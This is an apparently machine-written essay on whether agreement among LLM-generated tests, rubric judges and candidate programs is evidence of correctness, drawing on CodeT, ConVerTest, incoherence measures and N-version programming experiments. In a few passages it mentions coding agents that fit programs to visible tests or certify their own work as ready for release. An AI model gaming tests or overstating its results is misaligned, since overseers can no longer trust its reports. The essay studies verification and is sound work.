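# Does agreement among automatically generated tests and checks show that they are valid?

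## What generated checks are, and what it means for them to be valid

A generated check is a test, scoring rule or judgement that a large language model (an AI system that produces text and program code) writes to decide whether a piece of work is good. The work may be a program, a long answer to a question or another model's output. Programmers used to write most such tests by hand. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, cites earlier surveys in which manual unit testing can take more than 15% of development time. Models now write tests by the hundred, and they often write the programs too, so the same system produces both the work and the evidence that it is right.

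Whether agreement among hundreds of checks shows that they are right depends on what "right" means for a check. The word covers several properties, and a check can easily have some of them without the others.

### What a model produces

A check is any test that runs automatically on a piece of work, and the candidate is the program or answer being tested. For programs, the usual check is a unit test, which exercises one small part of the code. Chu and colleagues divide a unit test into one part that sets up the input and calls the program, and another that judges the output. A test of a function max(a, b) might supply 3 and 7 and compare the returned value with 7, the expected result. Software testers call the source of the expected result the oracle.

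The expected result is easy to get wrong because a model often has to predict it. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, the model finalizes its tests before any candidate program runs, so every expected output is a guess about what a correct program would do. Checks that apply together to the same task form a suite, and a candidate normally has to pass all of them.

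Much work, such as an essay or a research summary, has no single right output, but a model can apply a rubric, which is a list of separate things a good answer should do. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software in which a second model, the judge, checks one rubric item at a time and returns a verdict of MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS with a short explanation. If all items are yes-or-no, all weights are positive and the judge can assess every item, an answer's score is the total weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items.

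### What people use the checks for

One use of generated tests is to choose among candidate programs. A model writes many programs and many tests for the same problem, and the software keeps the program that does best on the tests. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used about 200 candidate programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model.

Researchers also use checks in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models. RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, has a section on factual accuracy that keeps a label only when two model judges agree on it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that about half of 20 items reviewed from that section had the wrong label. A statistical method had flagged those items as suspicious, so they don't give an error rate for the whole section, but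 they show that two judges can agree on a wrong label.

In training, a check can supply the reward, the signal a developer uses to make some behaviour more likely. Rao and Callison-Burch use rubric scores in this way. A weak check does more damage in training than in selecting outputs, because training pushes the model toward whatever passes. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that far more programs pass the visible tests than meet the specification, since tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs.

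Finally, a coding agent (a model that edits files, runs programs and fixes its own errors) can use its own tests to decide whether it has finished. In the workflow that Sion and April criticise, the agent writes the code, chooses the expected results, interprets the failures and reports that the change is ready for release.

### A rounding program that passes every test

Suppose a user asks for a program that will "round to the nearest whole number, halves up", so 2.5 should become 3. The model writes a program that uses Python's round() function, which returns 2 for 2.5.

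Python's round function works as intended, but it is the wrong function for this request. It used to round halves away from zero. Dickinson (2010) recorded in the notes to Python 3.0 that exact halves now round to the nearest even number. The official documentation, which Storchaka (2018) quoted on Python's bug tracker, gives the same rule, under which round(0.5) is 0 and round(1.5) is 2.

Now the model writes tests, and the test for 2.5 expects 2. The model may have copied the expected result from its program's output, or misread the request the same way twice. The program and tests agree, but both are wrong, and a program that follows the request returns 3 and fails. This is a shared error, meaning a mistake that appears in several checks, or in a check and a candidate, because they have a common source.

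OpenAI's GPT-4o made a similar programming mistake on a task from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems. The task, as printed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), requires 14.5 to become 15. *RM-Bench* (2024) reproduces GPT-4o's answer, which uses round() and includes an explanation that the function meets the requirement because it rounds halves away from zero. That explanation is wrong for current Python. Unit tests that GPT-4o did not write exposed the error. A test written by GPT-4o might also have exposed it, if the model had derived the expected result of 15 from the request. A false belief about round() makes the program wrong, but it makes the test wrong only if the expected result depends on the same belief or on the program's own output.

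Running every candidate on every test yields the pass matrix, the table that shows which candidate passes which test. Sun and colleagues write it as a grid B, in which the entry B<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if candidate i passes test j and 0 if it fails. With a third program that just drops the fraction, the rounding example looks like this:

| Candidate | 2.3 → 2 | 2.7 → 3 | 3.5 → 4 | 2.5 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
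| Uses round() (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rounds halves up (correct) | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Drops the fraction (wrong) | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The only program that passes every test is wrong. Even the test for 3.5 doesn't reveal the error, because rounding to the even neighbour and rounding up both give 4.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The top row shows agreement, since all four tests pass. Anyone can see this from the matrix without knowing what the user asked for. Reliability is a related property of the checks themselves. It is how consistently they give the same verdict, whether right or wrong. The test that expects 2 for 2.5 is perfectly reliable, since it will fail the correct program every time. For rubrics, the usual evidence of reliability is agreement between judges. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge three research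 systems on 931 rubric items, the judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whether a single test is correct depends on its input and its expected result. Three of the four rounding tests are correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) determines whether a model-written test is correct by comparing its expected output with a known true output for the same input. The input can also be at fault. *Automating Autograding* (2024) tried model-written suites on programs by beginning students, and valid solutions to two problems failed because four tests used situations that the problem statements had ruled out. A correct candidate that fails a check or suite is called a false rejection. The halves-up program is an example.

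If we remove the bad test and, to be safe, every other test that involves a half, we are left with 2.3 → 2 and 2.7 → 3. Both are clearly correct, and the correct program now passes, but so does the wrong one that uses round(). The suite lacks completeness, the degree to which it tests everything the task requires, so that no wrong candidate passes. The closest term in measurement theory is content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as covering the full scope of the thing in question, not just a subset that is easy to measure.

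A test suite can be incomplete even when nobody has misunderstood anything. Sion and April describe an agent that implements a specification correctly but tests only the behaviour it considered. If a later change breaks the untested behaviour, the suite will still pass.

Criterion validity is how well the verdicts of checks match an outside standard for what the checks are meant to measure. This reference standard may come from hidden tests, known-correct programs or expert ratings. For the three rounding programs, the request itself determines which verdicts are correct, so the correct verdicts can be counted. The detection rate in the table is the share of wrong candidates that a suite rejects.

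| Suite | Correct tests | False rejections | Detection rate | Verdicts that match the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four original tests | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Without any halves | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Without halves, plus 2.5 → 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Deleting the wrong test stopped the suite from rejecting a correct program but didn't help it detect incorrect ones. Detection required a new test for the case the model had gotten wrong. The last suite classifies all three candidates correctly but is still incomplete. If "up" means toward the larger number, −14.5 should round to −14, but a program that rounds halves away from zero would return −15. This program would pass because no test in the table has a negative input.

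With rubrics, too, agreement between judges and agreement with a standard are separate measurements. Rao and Callison-Burch report that a single model judge without worked examples matched the human grades in 78.0% of 819 decisions on a set of chemistry answers that people had already graded. The 78.5% agreement between judges is almost the same figure, but it comes from different material and doesn't measure how often judges match human grades. Two judges could agree with each other on every item and both differ from the human grades on a fifth of them.

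### Where the standard comes from

Assessing criterion validity requires a standard to compare against, and sometimes none exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) excludes criterion validity from its assessment on the grounds that properties such as a model's awareness of its own situation have no established gold-standard measure.

Sometimes the standard is itself doubtful. Another HumanEval task asks for the average of a run of integers, "round[ed] to the nearest integer", but doesn't say how to round halves. The version in *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (2023) has a reference program that calls round() and an example in which 26.5 becomes 26. A candidate that rounds halves up would fail that example, though many readers would call it correct. In a later Rust version of the task, the reference program always rounds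 down. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* classes this as a bug that the unit tests missed, and treats another program, which rounds halves up, as correct. But that program is also wrong by the example in the Python version. It is hard to say who made the error without first deciding what the task meant.

The rounding example avoided this problem only because the request stated its rule and the rows of the matrix were labeled "correct" and "wrong". In practice there are no such labels. We would see only that one program passes four tests, another three and another two, and counting passes would rank the round() program first. Finding out that the test for 2.5 is wrong requires a program known to be correct, but identifying such a program requires tests known to be correct. Sun and colleagues call this a circular dependency, and it affects every use of generated checks in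 which the model supplies both the checks and the work being checked.

Any attempt to get out of the circle by studying the matrix alone has to assume something about how errors arise. The common assumption is conditional independence: once it is known whether a candidate is correct, one check's verdict says nothing further about another's. In symbols, for two tests j and k and a candidate whose correctness is y,

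P(passes j and k | y) = P(passes j | y) × P(passes k | y).

Sun and colleagues regard this as standard when a model samples programs and tests independently of each other, but it is easy to break. For example, a second faulty test might expect 4.5 to become 4. Among the wrong programs, the one that uses round() and the one that drops the fraction pass both faulty tests, while one that rounds every fraction up fails both. The two tests give the same verdict on each of these programs, so the second adds a vote but no information. Writing code and tests in separate sessions does not guarantee independence either. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* used separate sessions and warns that the same misunderstanding can still appear in both.

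There are three views of what agreement shows. The first is that checks which arise separately are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, so their agreement is evidence that they are right. The second is that the checks may agree because they share a mistake. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that several indicators may agree because they have the same bias. The third is that only comparison with an explicit outside standard, itself open to correction, can establish validity. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) takes a position close to this on measures made by AI.

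## The case for treating agreement as evidence

A programming task usually allows one correct output for each input and many wrong ones. Correct programs therefore produce the same outputs, even if their code looks different. If separately written programs agree, they are probably correct, because otherwise they would all have to make the same mistakes, which is much less likely.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this argument. A model wrote ten programs for a contest problem, and all ten passed the examples in the problem statement. A solver (software that searches for inputs meeting given conditions) then looked for inputs on which the programs differed. It found no difference among seven of them, and all seven were correct. The other three differed from those seven and from one another. For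 instance, given the list [0, 0, −1], one of the three returned 1, while a correct program returned 0.

### From juries to odds

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet gave the argument its classic form in 1785, using juries. Suppose that jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability p, and that they err independently. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time in an 11-person jury and about 98% of the time in a 101-person jury. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single juror, and its probability of being right approaches 0 as the jury grows. With p = 0.4, the majority of a 101-person jury is right only about 2% of the time.

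Jurors choose between two answers, so any two who are wrong agree with each other. Generated tests and checks can usually be wrong in more ways, which makes agreement stronger evidence. Suppose a model predicts the expected result of a test and is right only 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over 60 wrong values. Two independent predictions are both right 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and share a wrong value 0.6% of the time (60 × 0.01 × 0.01). Matching predictions are therefore right about 96% of the time, even though the model is usually wrong. But if every error fell on the same wrong value, matching predictions would be right only about 31% of the time.

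For a candidate that passes several tests, Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Say each test passes correct work 90% of the time and wrong work 30% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and ten independent passes give

odds after = odds before × 3<sup>10</sup> = odds before × 59,049.

If only one candidate in a hundred is correct, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at about 596 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. None of these tests is very good on its own, since each passes three in ten wrong candidates.

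The calculation also allows for a faulty test. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so if a candidate passes nine tests and fails one, its odds still rise by a factor of about 2,800. But the two pass rates must differ. If wrong candidates passed as often as correct ones, each pass would multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged however many tests a candidate passed.

People still use a simple version of this idea. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) treats the share of a model's own tests that its program passes as a direct signal of correctness, and the share it fails as a measure of uncertainty.

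### CodeT: agreement between programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, turned the argument into a method for choosing among programs. The same model writes the programs and the tests. On HumanEval, they first deleted the worked examples from each problem, so that the model couldn't copy real tests, and then went through these steps:

1. The model writes 100 programs.
2. The model sees the problem again, this time with an empty function body and the first word of a test, and continues from there. It does this 100 times, and CodeT keeps up to five tests from each attempt, for a maximum of 500.
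3. CodeT runs every program on every test, which yields the pass matrix.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests go into one group.
5. Each group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose three programs pass the same six tests and five others pass the same four. The first group scores 18 and the second scores 20, so the second wins. In their experiments, however, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they thought passing more tests should matter more than having more programs in the group. That reverses the result:

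| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Programs × tests | √programs × tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 18 | **10.4** |
| B | 5 | 4 | **20** | 8.9 |

The square root did at least as well as the plain product in the trials. The choice between them is empirical, because the idea that errors rarely coincide doesn't determine how many programs should count as much as one test.

This kind of scoring can overcome a faulty test. In the rounding example, the wrong program passed four tests and the correct one passed three. If the model had written the correct program twice and the round() program once, the correct group would have won by 6 to 4, or by 4.2 to 4 using the square root of group size. On a HumanEval problem that involves checking whether every number in a list is below a threshold, a group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 tests. The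 correct group passed only 218 tests but contained 61 programs, so CodeT ranked it first.

CodeT's gains were large for the time. With code-davinci-002, then OpenAI's strongest model for writing code, a single program per problem solved 47.0% of HumanEval, while the programs CodeT chose solved 65.8%. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, the solve rate rose from 58.1% to 67.7%. On the much harder competition problems of CodeContests, it tripled from 0.7% to 2.1%, but almost all the problems remained unsolved.

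Agreement among programs and agreement with tests both contributed. Ranking groups only by how many programs they contained solved 55.9% of HumanEval problems, and ranking them only by how many tests they passed solved 58.4%. For the weaker code-cushman-001, ranking by tests alone was worse than not selecting at all (29.9% against 33.5%), while the combined score reached 44.5%. This is good evidence for relying on agreement, because the tests were misleading on their own but still helped when combined with agreement among programs.

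Chen, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often tests were "toxic", meaning that the known correct solution fails the test but at least one generated program passes it. The test that expects 2 for 2.5 is toxic. A toxic test adds to the score of a wrong group, while a wrong test that no program passes is harmless because it adds to no group's score. Models that wrote more accurate tests also wrote fewer toxic ones and tended to gain more from CodeT. CodeT gives every passed test equal weight, though some later methods weight tests by their agreement with other tests.

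On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT still ranked a different group of programs first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and attributed about 20% to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, uncovered corner cases and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

These results are from 2022 and used models that are long out of date. Cho and colleagues reran CodeT on seven newer but small models, with ten programs per problem. CodeT raised the models' average accuracy from 75.4% to 79.3% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more hidden tests, and from 56.5% to 61.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems. A perfect choice among the ten programs would have reached about 87% and 70%, so CodeT captured roughly a third of the possible gain on each.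 Their own method discards programs that fail the examples in the problem statement, then picks from the largest group of programs that the solver finds no difference between. It reached 82.6% and 64.7%. Some of that improvement must come from the examples, which are an outside standard and not a form of agreement.

### Does better arithmetic help?

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb, and calculating the probabilities might do better. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) builds a Bayesian model in which both programs and tests may be wrong. In this model, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. A wrong program passes correct tests at one unknown rate and wrong tests at another. The ideal strategy would consider every way of labeling the programs and tests as right or wrong, and choose the most probable one given the pass matrix. B4 approximates this strategy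 using prior assumptions about the unknown rates.

In the odds calculation, a 90% pass rate for correct programs would mean that nine tests in ten are right. Chen, Hong and colleagues report that B4 beat the strongest earlier rule by up to 12% on average in relative terms, and by up to 50% in the hardest situations, where few programs were correct.

Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, asked whether exact calculation within the same model would improve on B4's approximation. At the default settings, exact calculation changed none of 2,421 choices in one archive of pass matrices and none of 4,035 in another. Across 80 other settings in the second archive, it changed 85 of 107,600 choices. By Cai's measure of success there, four of the changes helped and five hurt. So the approximation is good enough, and any further improvement has to come from better prior assumptions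 or better evidence. Cai's check for whether exact calculation could change the choice doesn't show whether the chosen program is correct.

### ConVerTest: using agreement to clean up a suite

The matrix that CodeT uses to find a good program can also be used to find good tests. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Consistency Meets Verification* with a system called ConVerTest, which filters generated tests without needing a known solution.

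ConVerTest checks for agreement at two points. To write the tests, a model first produces stubs, each with a scenario and an input but no expected result. The model then completes each stub several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion, ignoring differences in formatting and variable names. Because the steps are separate, the model can look for unusual inputs without having to work out the expected results at the same time.

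Meanwhile the model drafts candidate programs. For each draft, it writes and answers questions about possible errors, then revises the draft if it finds a problem. ConVerTest runs every program on every test and scores groups of programs as CodeT did, including the square root. It uses a program from the best group as a stand-in for the known solution and keeps only the tests that this program passes.

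Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with three models on BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks draw on many software libraries, and on LBPP, a set of 161 problems written to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. They counted a test as valid if the benchmark's own solution passes it. ConVerTest has no access to that solution, so the comparison is a fair measure of the filter. The table's first three numeric columns give the percentage of tests that are valid, and the last gives the filter's recall, the percentage of valid tests it keeps.

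| Benchmark and model | Written in one step | After voting | After the filter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5 Mini | 61 | 72 | 86 | 95 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 35 | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54 | 73 | 88 | 93 |
| LBPP, GPT-5 Mini | 70 | 77 | 84 | 96 |
| LBPP, Gemma | 38 | 53 | 84 | 89 |

The percentage after the filter is also the filter's precision, the share of kept tests that are valid. The most striking case is Gemma on BigCodeBench-Hard, where nearly half the tests were wrong after voting. The filter reduced this to one in ten while keeping 90% of the valid tests. Line coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests run) and mutation score (the share of small planted faults that the tests catch) each fell by at most two points.

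The quality of the programs matters too. When Taherkhani and colleagues removed the step in which the model questions and revises its drafts, the programs got worse and the filter threw out more good tests. Recall fell for every model on both benchmarks, while precision mostly held steady.

This is probably the best experimental support for the view, since agreement alone removed most of the wrong tests. But between 9% and 16% of the surviving tests are still wrong. A wrong test survives only if the chosen program passes it, and a program that behaves like the benchmark's solution would fail it. So whenever a wrong test survives, the chosen program differs from that solution in the same way the test does. Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can fail when several outputs are wrong but consistent with each other.

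ConVerTest always picks some program as its reference, however weak the agreement. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a more cautious design for models that correct their own code. It estimates how reliable each candidate reference program is and adds generated reference tests only if at least one program scores above a threshold.

### What disagreement proves

Disagreement allows a much firmer conclusion than agreement does. Given 2.5, the round() program returns 2 and the halves-up program returns 3. At least one must be wrong, and we know this without knowing the correct way to round. Two copies of the round() program would agree on every input whether or not the program was correct.

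Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, base a measure called incoherence on this asymmetry. A model's incoherence on a task is the probability that two programs it writes separately give different outputs on a generated input. Its error is the probability that one such program gives a different output from a correct program. Whenever two programs differ, at least one of them is in error, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. Hence

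incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If two programs differ on 20% of inputs, their average error is at least 10%. But the amount of disagreement sets no upper limit on error, because a model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of zero and could have an error of 100%.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the programs ran on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's own. Where a model had made errors, incoherence was above zero on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them using the known solutions, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 is an identical order. The correlations for individual tasks were weaker, at 0.56 and 0.69.

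| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error where incoherence was zero | 19% | 5% |

The last row of this table directly measures how strong agreement is as evidence. When ten programs agreed on everything, their outputs were more likely to be right, but on MBPP almost one output in five was still wrong. Valentin and colleagues note that task descriptions can be ambiguous and known solutions can be wrong, so some of the apparent errors may not be real. Even so, complete agreement is modest evidence: by the odds calculation, it multiplied the odds that an output was right by about 1.9 on MBPP and 2.4 on HumanEval.

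Variety among the programs made errors easier to find. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten programs exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share exposed from 54% to 81%. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased it only from 68% to 74%. If all the programs share a mistake, running them on more inputs won't reveal it.

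Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false alarms. This holds if the task has a single correct behavior on every input. The HumanEval task that asks for a rounded average doesn't say how to round halves, so two defensible programs could return different answers. Inputs that the task rules out cause a similar problem, so Cho and colleagues give their solver any limits stated in the problem.

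*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) objects that incoherence relies on wrong programs differing from one another, which they may not always do. The inequality holds however similar the errors are, but the objection applies to anyone who concludes that programs are right because they agree.

### The assumption of conditional independence

Apart from that inequality, the arguments for treating agreement as evidence depend on conditional independence or something close to it. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors err independently, and the factor of 59,049 assumes that the ten tests are conditionally independent. If the tests are in effect copies of one test, ten passes multiply the odds by only 3.

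Methods that treat agreement as evidence rest on explicit assumptions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that a model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs will rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. They admit that the second assumption doesn't always hold. Chen, Hong and colleagues assume that whether a program passes a test depends only on whether that program and that test are correct. Cai proves results from the same assumptions but does not claim that they hold for the archived data.

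Since separate sessions alone don't secure this independence, designers can also try to produce the evidence in different ways. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's expected result both by running generated code and by having a model work through pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Code can contain bugs, and a model can lose track of a long calculation, so the two methods tend to fail under different conditions. DuET also gives extra weight to a method whose outputs all agree. But both methods start from the same problem description, so a model that misreads it can make the same mistake in both.

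## The case that agreement reflects a shared mistake

A model that misreads a task can write a program and a hundred tests that agree with one another and still miss what the user asked for. The pass matrix would look normal. Because every test would rest on the same reading of the task, a hundred tests would be no better evidence for that reading than one.

Sion and April use S for the written specification and Ŝ for how the builder, the coding agent that writes the program, interprets it. The builder derives both its program and its tests from Ŝ, and keeps revising until every test passes. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and the tests agree with each other but both depart from S, as in the rounding example.

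A model's checks can reflect its training data and habits as well as its reading of the task. GPT-4o's claim that round() rounds halves away from zero was true of old versions of Python. If the claim came from old code in the training data, it may recur in any session, however carefully the model reads the request. Similarly, a model that seldom accounts for negative numbers is likely to overlook them in both its program and its tests. A fresh session may produce a new reading of the task, but it doesn't change the training data or the habits. Sion and April expect a second agent to help only if it hasn't picked up the builder's interpretation, for example from the builder's code, reasoning or tests. They warn that some of the overlap may remain if both agents run on the same model.

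Self-testing can also fail when the builder reads the specification correctly but fits its program to the visible tests or tests only part of the specification. A builder fits its program to the tests only under some pressure to pass them, whereas an agent with no incentive to cheat can still misread the specification.

Even the specification can be the source of a shared mistake. If it fails to say what the user needs, the program, its tests and an independent tester can all follow it and be wrong. Checking against the specification can't reveal this, so Sion and April have a person approve in advance what the program must demonstrate.

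### N-version programming

Software engineers had much the same argument about human programmers in the 1980s. Engineers often install critical hardware in triplicate because identical parts rarely wear out at the same moment. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed a similar approach for software, called N-version programming. Several people or teams work separately from one specification, all N programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. Avizienis said the method's effectiveness depended on separate work making similar errors unlikely, which he called a conjecture.

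If the conjecture held, each program could be less reliable and need less testing. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a suggestion that buyers could even order programs by mail from hobbyists.

Some real systems responded to disagreement between programs. In the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, two programs ran on different processors, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Other engineers proposed running two programs on huge numbers of inputs and accepting an output as correct whenever both produced it. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had done this. Neither experiment could have caught a wrong output that both programs produced.

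Cost kept N-version programming mostly within safety-critical work. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models make programs so cheap to write.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. The students were not to discuss the project with one another. Each program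 then had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have led to the same fault being removed from all of them.

The researchers ran the students' programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, already tested on several million cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99.03% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

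On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. Programs written far apart also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

Some of these failures came from the same gap in knowledge. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which it made another program fail. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake. About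 half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average majority of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on about 1. Agreement among these programs was therefore substantial evidence that an output was correct, but much weaker evidence than the usual assumption of independence implies.

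### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students repeatedly criticised the experiment. They said that the programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for variety. In their own experiment at UCLA, teams wrote six programs in six languages from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

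Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs' failures coincided. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's own programs came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. They also argued that the UCLA specification was long because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to vary their programs.

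The objection that matters most for the value of agreement came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, who argued that a vote yields a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. He was right that two programs that fail differently will disagree, which reveals an error. But each program in the experiment returned 241 yes-or-no values, and two programs that are both wrong about a yes-or-no value must agree. When the votes were recounted value by value, the results were the same.

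In a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, researchers used a development method close to UCLA's and again rejected independence. John Kelly, who had been among the critics, and Knight both co-wrote the paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, not that N-version programming was useless. Their programs were also small, at most about a thousand lines. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can confirm independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

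Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest that this is because people who write test data probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. They admit that nobody had data on how testing affects shared faults. The UCLA experiment fits the idea, although the numbers are tiny. Later testing there found only five more faults, two of them identical. Testing seems to remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones.

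### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can fail together. Suppose a large population of programmers writes the same program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs fail on input x. Pick two of the programs at random. On input x, each fails with probability θ(x). The two picks are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

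P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate. If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]². The extra term, the variance, measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 10% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 90% cause no failures. The average failure rate is then 5%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs (0.05 × 0.05). They actually fail together on 2.5% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is ten times as many. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance in the failure rate across inputs. When one program fails on an input, another has a 50% chance of failing on it too, compared with an average of 5% across all inputs.

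Voting doesn't help in this example. On a hard input each program is as likely to fail as to succeed, so a majority vote fails half the time, whether there are 3 programs or 301. The voting system fails on 5% of inputs, the same as a single program. If failures were independent, a vote among three programs would fail on only 0.7% of inputs.

When more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs to a majority vote makes the result on that input worse, just as adding jurors does in Condorcet's model when each juror is usually wrong. This can happen even if the average program is right on nearly every input. If there is no such input, voting can still help, but it may take many more programs than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee described a hypothetical population of programs that fail on one in 5,000 inputs on average, with no more than a tenth of them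 failing on any one input. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, while the formula that assumes independent failures gave five.

The same reasoning applies to programs that a language model writes. Each new session is like picking another programmer at random. The picks may be independent, but the programs will still tend to fail on whatever is hard for that model. So CodeT's assumption that a model samples its programs and tests independently can be true even if their errors are not independent.

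### A ceiling on the evidence

A shared mistake limits how much evidence any number of checks can supply. Take the earlier odds calculation, with pass rates of 90% for correct work and 30% for wrong work, but let 20% of wrong candidates rest on a misreading that every test shares. The tests can't distinguish these candidates from correct ones, so they pass 90% of the time too. For ten passes,

P(ten passes | correct) = 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.349

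P(ten passes | wrong) = 0.2 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> + 0.8 × 0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.070.

The likelihood ratio is about 5, compared with 59,049 for independent tests. If one candidate in a hundred is correct, a candidate that passes all ten tests has only a 4.8% chance of being correct, compared with 99.8% if the tests were independent.

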